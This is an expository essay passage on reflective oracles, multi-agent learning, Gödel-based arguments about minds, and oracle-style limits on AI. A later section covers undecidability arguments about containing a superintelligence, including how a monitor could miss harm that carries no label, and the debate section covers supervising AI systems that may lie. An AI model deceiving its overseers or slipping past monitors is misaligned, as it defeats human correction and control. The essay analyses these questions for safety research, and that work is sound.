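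With infinitely many queries, a more general fixed-point argument replaces the graph. Fallenstein and colleagues also give an easier proof for a finite set of queries whose machines call the oracle only about one another and a limited number of times. They turn the queries into a game in which each query is a player who chooses yes or no. A player who chooses no scores p, and one who chooses yes scores the probability that M outputs 1, given everyone's choices. The player therefore prefers yes if this probability is above p and no if it is below, as the two conditions require.

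A machine that makes several calls needs a separate random answer for each one, so the game also has players who copy the first group and players whose payoffs keep the copies accurate. With three queries and at most two calls per query, the game has 15 players. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can choose at random, and the first group's probabilities in that equilibrium are the oracle's answers.

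### Two agents playing Matching Pennies

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions with a single query. It describes a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2,

where values lie between 0 and 1. It then asks whether this probability is greater than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. For example, if action 0 is worth 1 and action 1 is worth 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the agent takes action 0. In a tie the oracle may answer either way, and either action is best.

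To work out these values, E may have to simulate a world that contains other agents of the same kind. The simulation does not loop forever, because each simulated agent makes one query and stops.

In Matching Pennies, the first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. For the first player, heads is worth b and tails is worth 1 − b, so its machine E outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b. In effect, the first player asks whether the second is more likely to choose heads, and chooses heads if so. For the second player, heads is worth 1 − a and tails is worth a, so its machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

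If b is more than one half, the first player always chooses heads, so the second always chooses tails and b is 0, a contradiction. If b is less than one half, the first player always chooses tails, so the second always chooses heads and b is 1, also a contradiction. So b must be one half, and a must be one half by the same reasoning. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, since neither agent's program contains a rule for mixing heads and tails.

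Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in any game between agents of this kind, the agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their queries meet its conditions. Every Nash equilibrium is produced by some reflective oracle. Classical game theory needs a list of the players, whereas these agents need only a program that describes the world, with the other players included like any other object.

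### A class that contains its own best players

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, extends this from agents that make a single choice to agents that act and learn forever. The argument has four main steps.

1. We fix one reflective oracle and list all the machines that can use it. Each machine describes a possible environment.
2. As in AIXI, we give each environment a weight and combine them into a mixture. A machine with the oracle can compute this mixture, so the mixture is also on the list.
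3. A machine with the oracle can also find an action that is best according to the mixture, by comparing the values of the actions as before. The ideal agent is therefore no more powerful than the machines it considers.
4. A computable game together with other agents of this kind forms another environment on the list, so each agent gives it positive weight.

A list of all the machines includes some that sometimes run for ever without giving an output. No program can remove these from the list, so the oracle fills the gaps they leave in the probabilities. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5, but is free to answer either way in between. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues,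 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which the oracle picks one number from 0.3 to 0.5 and answers as if that were the machine's true probability of outputting 1.

### What the agents learn to play

A grain of truth guarantees that agents learn to predict what they will see, but does not always lead them to act well. Whether they do depends on what they know and how they choose their actions.

| What the agents know | How they choose | What they are proved to do |
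|---|---|---|
| The game and every agent's strategy | Best reply | Play a Nash equilibrium |
| A repeated game in which they see all moves, but not the other agents' strategies | Best reply to their beliefs | Come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game |
| Neither the game nor the other agents | Best reply to their beliefs | May never come close to one |
| Neither the game nor the other agents | Thompson sampling | Become ever more likely to play a near-best reply |

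Wyeth and colleagues proved the result in the second row. The 2016 work had claimed a similar result without constructing the class of strategies it needed, and had wrongly said that each player must know that the others are Bayesian. Their theorem is striking because players who always choose the best reply have no built-in reason to randomise, yet in Matching Pennies they end up choosing heads about half the time if they care little about later rounds.

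The same game provides a counterexample for the third row. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always chooses heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Each could win every round by responding correctly to the other's strategy, but both have dogmatic priors that make any change of strategy look disastrous, so neither tries one.

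Thompson sampling avoids this because the agent acts for a while as if a randomly chosen environment were real, and so tries actions it otherwise wouldn't. In the limit, each agent's strategy is almost certainly within any chosen margin of the best reply. This holds for any computable game, even if the agents don't know at the start that other agents exist. The agents may still have wrong beliefs about situations that never arise, so a threat that nobody tests may remain effective.

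These results can be reconciled with earlier proofs that rational players cannot learn to predict one another. John Nachbar showed that four reasonable conditions on a class of strategies cannot all hold, and the class built with a reflective oracle violates one of them, purity. Purity requires that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random one gives at least some fixed probability. But one strategy in the oracle class queries the oracle in round t for what the t-th machine on the list would do, then does the opposite. Each deterministic machine on the list therefore takes an action in some round that this strategy would never take.

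Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave a different argument in 2001. A rational player randomises only if two actions have exactly the same value. If the rewards change by small random amounts, exact ties have probability zero, so the players stop randomising. They must then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class can contain only countably many games, so it does not allow arbitrary changes to the rewards. The oracle's freedom to fill gaps in the probabilities also lets it adjust the players' beliefs until two actions are exactly equal. This answers the objection mathematically, but the equilibrium then depends on a precise adjustment by the oracle, which has no obvious equivalent in ordinary learning programs.

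### Approximating the oracle

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program can approach it with guesses that eventually settle. The program searches through partial oracles, which at stage k answer only the first k queries on a list, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It checks a partial oracle by running the machines in those queries for k steps and seeing whether their outputs already violate a condition. If the partial oracle passes, the program tries to extend it to the next query with finer rounding. If no extension passes, the program goes back and changes an earlier choice.

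Each stage has finitely many tables, and a true reflective oracle, suitably rounded, passes every check. The program therefore changes each earlier choice only finitely many times, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle.

Wyeth and Hutter consider this a strong point in favour of reflective AIXI, which uses a mixture of machines with a reflective oracle. It gives the agent a natural approximation, and a better computability result than anyone has proved for AIXI without a margin of error. They still see a serious limitation, because reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power and it is therefore unclear how it would treat improvements to its own reasoning.

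The approximation also explains why reflective oracles are not halting oracles in general. Suppose a machine T could use any reflective oracle to determine whether each program halts, answering correctly with probability above one half.

1. We could ask the reflective oracle whether T is more likely to output 1 than 0. The answer would be certain, so we would have a method for solving the halting problem without error.
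2. A method for solving the halting problem lets a machine compute anything limit computable to any chosen accuracy. It could therefore calculate the probabilities with which the limit-computable reflective oracle gives its answers.
3. We write a machine that calculates, without asking, how likely that oracle is to predict that the machine will output 1. The machine then does the less likely thing.
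4. This machine involves no randomness, so the oracle must predict its output with certainty. But whatever the oracle predicts, the machine does the opposite, so T cannot exist.

The proof shows that no single method extracts the answers to the halting problem from every reflective oracle, but a particular reflective oracle may still contain them. Wyeth and colleagues note that for any probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle allows a machine to compute it. This is possible because the conditions on a reflective oracle do not limit the output probabilities it assigns to a machine that runs for ever on every input. An oracle could answer as if such a machine's output on input n were 1 when the n-th program stops and 0 when it does not.

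### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy. AIXI plans by searching through all its possible future actions. Self-AIXI instead uses a mixture of strategies to predict what it will do later, and chooses the current action that is best if those predictions are right. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to people, who make plans without being sure they will follow them. Practical learning systems do something similar when they train a model to imitate the results of a search that takes a lot of computation, then use that model to guide later searches.

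Self-AIXI's predictions can become accurate only if its own strategy is among those it considers. This is a grain of truth problem with only one agent. Catt and colleagues assumed that a suitable class of strategies exists, and Wyeth and colleagues constructed one with a reflective oracle. It is still unproved that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI, because the existing proof holds only if an arbitrary departure from the predicted strategy does not make the agent's later choices much worse. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that this condition fails for mixtures based on Solomonoff's prior.

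That work, by researchers mainly at Google, replaces the separate models of self and environment with a single mixture of "universes". Each universe generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, so the agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If an agent believes the other will make the same choice with probability q, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q from defecting. It therefore cooperates if q is more than 5/7 (about 71 per cent).

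In classical game theory, defecting is rational because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents also reason causally, so they defect. A reflective oracle can support agents that reason this way or agents that don't. It makes their predictions of one another consistent, but does not show which way of using those predictions is rational.

The main convergence result in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is that agents of this kind, if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's strategy is nearly the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. The result does not establish that these beliefs are correct. For example, an agent that always cooperates because it expects its opponent to mirror it never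 finds out what would have happened if it had defected.

To obtain the grain of truth, the researchers use either an ordinary reflective oracle or a new one, the reflective universal inductor oracle, which they prove exists. The new oracle answers whether a universal predictor gives the next digit a probability above p. The predictor is a mixture of machines that can use this oracle, so it also predicts worlds in which agents rely on its predictions. Unlike an ordinary reflective oracle, the new one does not redistribute the probability of machines that run forever, which makes the predictor more like Solomonoff induction. But with the new oracle, all agents must have the same prior, and a limit on queries per output lets them plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The researchers do not know whether a given prior allows more than one such predictor.

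### How much depends on the oracle the agents share

All the results about several agents assume that the agents share one oracle. Some conclusions hold for every reflective oracle. The class always includes every computable strategy and its own ideal agents, and the convergence theorems always hold. These conclusions are enough to show that equally powerful agents can reason about one another without contradiction, which ordinary programs and halting oracles do not allow in general.

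How the agents act can depend heavily on which oracle they use. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must keep left or right. They pass safely if they choose the same side. Both keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, both keeping right is another, and both tossing a fair coin is a third. Each equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it, so the oracle determines which one the drivers play, as a traffic law or custom might among people. The same drivers always pass safely with an oracle for either of the first two equilibria, but crash half the time with an oracle for the third.

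If the drivers have different oracles, one oracle may predict that both will keep left while the other predicts that both will keep right. Each driver makes the best choice according to its own oracle, and they crash. A driver might learn to avoid this over repeated meetings if the other's behaviour follows a pattern that a program can produce. In general, though, a strategy that uses one reflective oracle need not be in the class of strategies built from another, so the grain of truth may be lost.

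Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend when one agent is predicting itself, since the agent can use the same oracle to model itself and its surroundings. They also doubt that Nash equilibria describe rational play when strategies are private. For example, in rock, paper, scissors, someone who has often seen an opponent choose rock may sensibly choose paper instead of picking at random.

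Agents could perhaps share an oracle by running the same published search for one. The search would have the same limit for each agent, so they would only need to agree on the procedure. But a real agent has to act before it knows that the search has settled, and two agents that have searched for different lengths of time may be using different answers. The convergence theorems apply to the strategies that the search approaches in the limit, not to agents acting on its provisional answers. Agents with finite resources cannot obtain a finished reflective oracle, just as they cannot be the perfect reasoner that Fallenstein and colleagues call unrealistic. Anyone applying these results to two actual programs has to show that the programs' provisional predictions of each other are good enough when they act.

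## Arguments that machines are limited because they lack an oracle

No real machine has an oracle, so any ability that requires one is beyond every real machine. People have used this reasoning to argue that computers cannot think as we do, that an AI system cannot improve itself without outside help, and that nobody could guarantee that a very powerful one would stay contained. A related argument is that AI engineers would fail even with a great deal of idealised help. The theorems behind these arguments are mostly correct, and the mistakes tend to come from applying a theorem about all programs to a particular mind or machine.

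### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. Any consistent machine that proves truths of arithmetic has a Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove. Lucas held that he could see that this sentence is true, so the machine was not a full model of his mind. If someone added the sentence to the machine, Lucas could find a new one that the improved machine could not prove.

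The physicist Roger Penrose gave the argument a more careful form in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), using programs in place of formal systems.

1. Suppose a program A contains every method that mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Given a program and an input, A stops only when it has established that the program runs for ever on that input.
2. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that it is never wrong about this.
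3. We write a program K that takes the text of any program and uses A to examine whether that program runs for ever on its own text. K stops if A stops, and otherwise runs for ever.
4. We give K its own text. K then stops only if A establishes that K runs for ever.
5. If K stopped, A would be wrong. Since A is sound, K runs for ever, and A never establishes this.
6. But we have just established it. So A did not contain all our methods.

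Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not discover mathematical truths by following an algorithm they could know to be sound. The argument needs this knowledge at step 5. Without it, we have shown only that K runs for ever *if* A is sound, and a program can prove that conditional as well as we can. In 1960 Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument. To outdo the machine, a person would have to see that A is sound, but a program containing every mathematician's methods would be far too large for anyone to check. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested that the argument leaves open the possibility that we are machines but cannot find out which machines we are.

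Penrose also gave an argument that does not require anyone to inspect A. Suppose I know that my mathematical reasoning is sound, and assume that I am the program A. Then I can conclude that A is sound, and that it remains sound when I add the assumption "I am A". So the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But I reached that conclusion using only A and the added assumption, so the enlarged system has proved its own Gödel sentence, which no consistent system can do. So I am not A, whichever program A is.

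The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from the claim to know one's own soundness. A reasoner that is certain of its own soundness, and can reason about that certainty, reaches the same contradiction whether or not it is a machine. We can avoid the contradiction by giving up the certainty and still assume that we are programs. This also fits the evidence, since mathematicians sometimes publish false proofs. Löb's theorem created a similar obstacle for the agents that MIRI studied, which had to trust their successors.

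### Whether the argument also rules out oracle machines

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose allows the mind to be computational in some sense, though not in a way that a Turing machine could match. Penrose's argument applies equally to machines with a halting oracle, because it relativises, meaning that it still works when every machine in it has the same oracle. Let A be a machine with a halting oracle that contains all our methods for establishing that such machines never stop. We can build K from A as before, with the same oracle, and A again fails to establish that K runs for ever.

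If the argument shows that a mind is not a program, it also shows that a mind is not a machine with a halting oracle or any stronger oracle. Penrose accepts in *Shadows of the Mind* that his reasoning applies to oracle machines too. This is a very strong conclusion, given that nobody has ever seen humans do what even the halting oracle, the weakest of these, does.

MIRI's paper on tiling agents offers the more general reply that a theory of intelligence is too demanding if it requires a halting oracle. Nobody has shown that humans have one, yet everybody accepts that humans are intelligent.

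By 2026 AI systems were proving new theorems in research mathematics. This supports Wyeth's view that people drew the wrong lesson about computers from Gödel's theorem, but it does not refute Penrose's argument. If a theorem has a proof in a standard formal system, a program that searches through all proofs will eventually find it, so Penrose's argument does not depend on programs being unable to prove such theorems. The new theorems still show that a great deal of mathematics requires no ability beyond computation.

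### The mind as a partial halting oracle

In *Using Turing Oracles in Cognitive Models of Problem-Solving*, Jonathan Bartlett proposes modelling the human mind as a halting oracle. The usual objection is that people cannot answer halting questions in general. For example, nobody knows whether a program that searches for an odd perfect number (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) would ever find one and stop.

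The engineer Eric Holloway defends the proposal in Mind Matters' *Human intelligence as a halting oracle*. He argues that the mind could be a partial halting oracle, which answers some, but not all, of the questions that no program can answer in general. To show that the idea is coherent, he takes the set of problems that a full halting oracle solves and removes one. The remaining set is still infinite and undecidable.

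Holloway also argues that a partial oracle would have visible effects. Suppose we search through all possible programs for one that does a certain job. Many candidates run for ever, and the search wastes time on them. An oracle that recognised even some of these would make the search faster. He therefore thinks we could infer that an oracle was present if that were the best explanation of how a search succeeded.

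Partial oracles exist mathematically, but removing one problem from an oracle leaves it exactly as powerful, because a program can store the missing answer. In the 1950s, Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed oracles of intermediate strength.

It would be much harder to show that people have an oracle than that machines lack one. An ordinary program can also recognise many runs that never end, for instance by noticing a repeated configuration, and abandoning them speeds up its search. Any finite record of correct answers could have come from some ordinary program. If we let the oracle be partial in whatever way matches people's failures, no failure could count against the claim that people have one.

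The history of the Busy Beaver problem suggests that people answer halting questions by slow and ordinary means. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked, in effect, how long a Turing machine with a given number of states can run before it stops. An online group of volunteers finished working out the answer for machines with five states and two symbols in 2024. They wrote programs that recognise various kinds of endless run, and dealt separately with the machines that these programs could not settle. The behaviour of one six-state machine depends on a question much like the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, and nobody knows whether that machine stops.

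### Self-improvement and Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short program can print it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. This differs from the everyday meaning of "complex". In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a program that contains only the laws of physics and generates the whole universe from them. The universe might then have a complexity of about 500 bits. The Earth alone would have a much higher complexity, because a program that printed only the Earth would also have to specify where in the universe to find it.

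The argument that a closed system cannot improve itself relies on two facts about this measure. First, a closed system's starting program determines everything it later becomes, so its complexity cannot grow, except by the few bits needed to specify how long it has been running (about 60 for a billion billion steps). Second, a program that solves the halting problem for all programs of up to *n* bits must itself have about *n* bits or more. Otherwise, adding a few lines to it would produce a program of fewer than *n* bits that does the opposite of whatever the solver predicts it will do.

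These facts put a fixed limit on how much of the halting problem a closed system can ever solve. Yudkowsky writes that he would be astonished if any Turing machine with 500 states could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states. But a closed system may be far below its limit, so the limit does not show that the system needs outside information to become better at mathematics.

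A chess program can improve without outside information. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and random play, and trained by playing against itself. Within hours it played better than one of the strongest conventional chess programs. Its training used random numbers, but a short program can generate numbers that serve as well. The trained network had millions of parameters, yet its Kolmogorov complexity need not have been much greater than that of the program that trained it.

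Yudkowsky gives the example of a short program that simulates evolution by running a competition among 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. The winner may be an intricate creature, but its complexity is no greater than that of the code for the competition. He also imagines a 400-bit program that unfolds into a civilisation spanning many galaxies, with all the mathematics its inhabitants discover. Even that civilisation could not answer some questions about quite small Turing machines, so the limit is real, but it is far above anything that a person or an existing AI system can do.

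Opening the system to the outside world would not easily raise this limit. Suppose a light in the sky flashed the correct answers to halting questions. An observer could not generally verify them, and would have to trust the light from the start. Nor could the system learn from outside a proof it could never have found by itself, because with unlimited memory it could write out every possible experience of a given length and its own reaction to each.

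A closed system lacks information about which of many possible worlds it is in, and thinking cannot supply it. A real system also has limited time and memory, so reading a proof may save it a search it could never finish. These are good reasons to give an AI system access to the world, but they do not show that the system could not improve without that access.

### Whether undecidability prevents containment

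Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program could guarantee to contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. They require a containment program to determine whether running a program R on an input D would harm people, then block R if so and allow it to run if not. They prove that no program can determine this for every R and D.

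1. Suppose a program called Harm always finishes and correctly answers whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Take any Turing machine T and any input I. We write a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I and, if T stops, carries out an action that harms people.
3. Running T cannot harm anyone, because T has no contact with the outside world. So HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise harms nobody.
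4. Harm's answer about HaltHarm therefore settles whether T stops on I.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I. No program can do that, so Harm does not exist.

With a halting oracle, a single query would settle whether HaltHarm ever reaches the harmful action.

To apply this theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it must be able to simulate any Turing machine, that its input may include any program, and that harmful actions are available to it. They conclude that the best we can hope for is a small but positive rate of error. They also cite Rice's theorem to argue that we could not always recognise a superintelligence if we had one. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program computes something with a given property, unless all programs do or none do. It does not rule out learning from a particular machine's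 design, or from tests, that the machine is superintelligent.

Researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers need to predict particular programs, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, we can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

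### Programs that engineers can check

A problem that is undecidable for programs in general may be easy for programs designed to be checked. The simplest method is to require every program to come with a proof that it is safe. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, even though finding one may be impossible. A checker that blocks every program without a valid proof will block many harmless ones, but it will never allow one that breaks the safety condition. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues implies that such a checker must make mistakes, but they can all be false alarms.

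In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, an operating system kernel, behaves as its specification requires. The team did not need to solve the halting problem, because they designed the program so that they could prove how it behaves. The difficulty was the amount of work, since the proof took about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of code.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply, arguing that verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. CSER answer that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that solving useful problems does not require running them. They add that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, yet we do not call people unpredictable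 in principle.

CSER's first answer has become less convincing, because AI agents now routinely write and run programs. But the proof also requires that the program be able to cause harm when it finishes. Web browsers run code written by strangers, but limit what that code can do to the rest of the computer. If a system can run any program but can output only a single digit from 0 to 9, we know that it will never output anything else, even if we cannot predict which digit it will output or whether it will output one at all.

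HaltHarm would be easy to contain. A monitor could watch each step and stop the program just before the harmful action, without predicting whether T would halt. This works because the proof treats harm as a single labelled action. Real systems do not label their harmful actions, and an email that manipulates someone may look like any other email. A halting oracle would not solve this problem, because we would first have to define harm precisely enough to ask the oracle about it.

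Large neural networks are also not designed to make their behaviour provable, and nobody knows how to verify that one will behave well in every situation. CSER agree that complex programs may have consequences nobody foresees, and regard this as a great potential risk. Containing a superintelligence may therefore be impossible in practice, but the halting theorem does not prove that it is.

### Learning human behaviour from perfect data

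van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, start by making the task easier than it really is. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Whenever she asks, she receives a perfect example of a situation and of how a person might behave in it. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists. If she cannot succeed, it seems that real engineers with messy data cannot either.

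The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, also has a very low standard for success. Each situation s is a string of n bits. Out of a set B of possible behaviours, a smaller set Bₛ is human-like in that situation. Given samples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours, Dr Ingenia must find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

If 5 out of 100 behaviours are human-like, an algorithm that picks at random succeeds 5 per cent of the time. With ε(n) equal to 0.01, A has to succeed 6 per cent of the time. The required advantage may shrink as situations become longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than this.

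Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no method can do this in polynomial time, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem. Like most results of this kind, it assumes that the hardest problems in NP have no fast solution, even for programs that toss coins, which is unproved but widely believed. The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which we receive sample n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. We know in advance that either some fast program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. For strings of 400 bits, "noticeably" might mean an advantage of one in a million. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is intractable.

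1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. We give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour, and set the size limit K equal to k.
3. We run the method many times, test each resulting program on new samples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, at least one run will almost certainly produce a program that does noticeably better than chance. An advantage of 1 in 400 would show up clearly in a million new samples.
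5. If no program of that size does better than chance, none of the runs can produce one.
6. The learning method would therefore give us a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may seem human-like but will differ from people in a vast number of situations. They also reject modelling abilities such as language and reasoning separately and then combining them, because this would be another fast way to do what the theorem rules out.

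### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D changes its meaning during the argument. D is at first the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The samples in step 2 therefore need not resemble human behaviour, so a method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and still fail on them without contradiction.

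If Dr Ingenia's method had to work for every such distribution, the proof would be correct, but it would show only that no fast method can learn everything a fast program can do. Computer scientists have known this in outline since the 1980s. A cryptographic hash function, for example, is quick to compute, but its output is designed to have no pattern that anyone could learn. Human behaviour, by contrast, has a lot of structure. A person playing chess makes legal moves, and a person writing English mostly produces English words.

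Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. We could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" throughout without changing the mathematics, so the argument would also show that no program can feasibly learn to classify these photographs. Neural networks have learned to do this since 2012. The argument would even apply to the trivial task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

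The low standard for success also makes the conclusion easier to test. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, no feasible system could imitate people noticeably better than chance in long and complicated situations. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, even after thousands of words of context. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that these situations are still simple compared with the whole of human life, and that careful tests reveal large differences between models and people. Such differences may well exist, but they fall far short of the failure to beat chance that the theorem concerns.

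Dr Ingenia's task is easier than a real engineer's because her data are perfect, but harder because she must be able to learn any distribution. Her failure therefore does not show that real engineers must fail.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard distributions, since people can carry out algorithms, including encryption, with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy replies that if the data leave out a secret key, nobody's inability to learn to predict the encrypted messages is surprising, and it is weak evidence about human intelligence. If the data include the person's working, the task may become much easier. A successful proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to allow for learning methods that happen to suit the kinds of pattern found in human behaviour, as some neural networks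 suit those found in photographs.

According to Guerzhoy, Iris van Rooij, the lead researcher, considers it important that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from. He answers that these still include distributions full of strings that no person would ever produce. His objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. He claims only that nobody has proved that machines cannot learn human-like behaviour, not that he has shown they can.

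In his 2026 paper on scepticism about language models, Guerzhoy argues from the fact that physical processes on Earth produced people. If producing creatures with human language is intractable, he says, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This overlooks the possibility that evolution solved an easy problem from a hard family. Intractability describes how quickly the resources needed to solve a whole family of problems grow, and such a family can include easy problems. Similarly, learning human behaviour may be easy even though learning arbitrary distributions is hard.

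## Human judgement modelled as an oracle

Dr Ingenia's perfect examples came from an imagined device that stood in for real people. Researchers who study AI supervision use a similar device to prove what can be done. Their oracle is a person who answers any small question correctly, and they ask how far such a person can supervise machines that may be lying. Unlike halting oracles, people who answer small questions exist, so experimenters can measure how far they fall short of the ideal.

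### Debate before a limited judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a game in which two systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements before a human judge picks the winner. In one example, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for Bali is a tree of every possible point and reply, but a debate follows a single branch. If both debaters are strong, each has picked its best line of argument, so the result of one branch is evidence about the whole tree.

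For its main theorem, "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a program that can check a small claim in polynomial time. Under optimal play, debate before this judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Counting primes is one such problem, because a program can test the numbers one by one and remember only the count so far. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Her opponent, Bob, can ask her how many are below 8 and how many are not. Her two counts must add up to 7, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one and asks her to split it again, until the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

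1. Alice has to split her count. She claims 4 primes from 0 to 7 and 3 from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the second claim.
2. She claims 1 prime from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second claim.
3. She claims 1 prime in 12 and 13, and 1 in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the second claim.
4. She claims that 14 is not prime but 15 is. Bob challenges the claim about 15.
5. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

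The judge only adds a few pairs of numbers and tests one number. Alice cannot avoid being caught by lying elsewhere, because a wrong total has at least one wrong half. For numbers of up to 300 digits, the debate would take about 1,000 rounds. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10¹⁵⁰ steps. The theorem therefore assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The proposal also depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle for any particular setting.

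### Why the proof must work with any oracle

IP = PSPACE shows that a single prover, without a second debater, can convince a limited verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. However, the proof needs a formula for every step of the computation, and nobody has one for a person's judgement of whether a contract clause is fair. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, which holds that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Debate does relativise, because the judge can put the last disputed question to the oracle however the oracle reaches its answer.

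A single prover cannot do this for every computation, because if a result depends on a million answers all being right, a verifier with no opponent to point out the false one has to check nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the result would not change if a small fraction of the answers were wrong. If that fraction is 1 per cent, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than 1 per cent of the answers to change the result, and 300 random checks will find a false one with about 95 per cent probability. They consider the assumption natural for human judgement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer would not mean much.

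### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) remove the need for unlimited computing power. They treat a task as an oracle machine whose program is a set of written instructions and whose oracle is human judgement. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Most steps are routine, but some require judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw.

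In the simplest version, Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, Bob points to a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, and wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge asks the oracle doesn't grow with T. The debaters can consult the oracle too, but they do this by predicting what a person would say, so only the judge's questions take up human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies a related quantity, the number of bits of the debate that the judge has to inspect.

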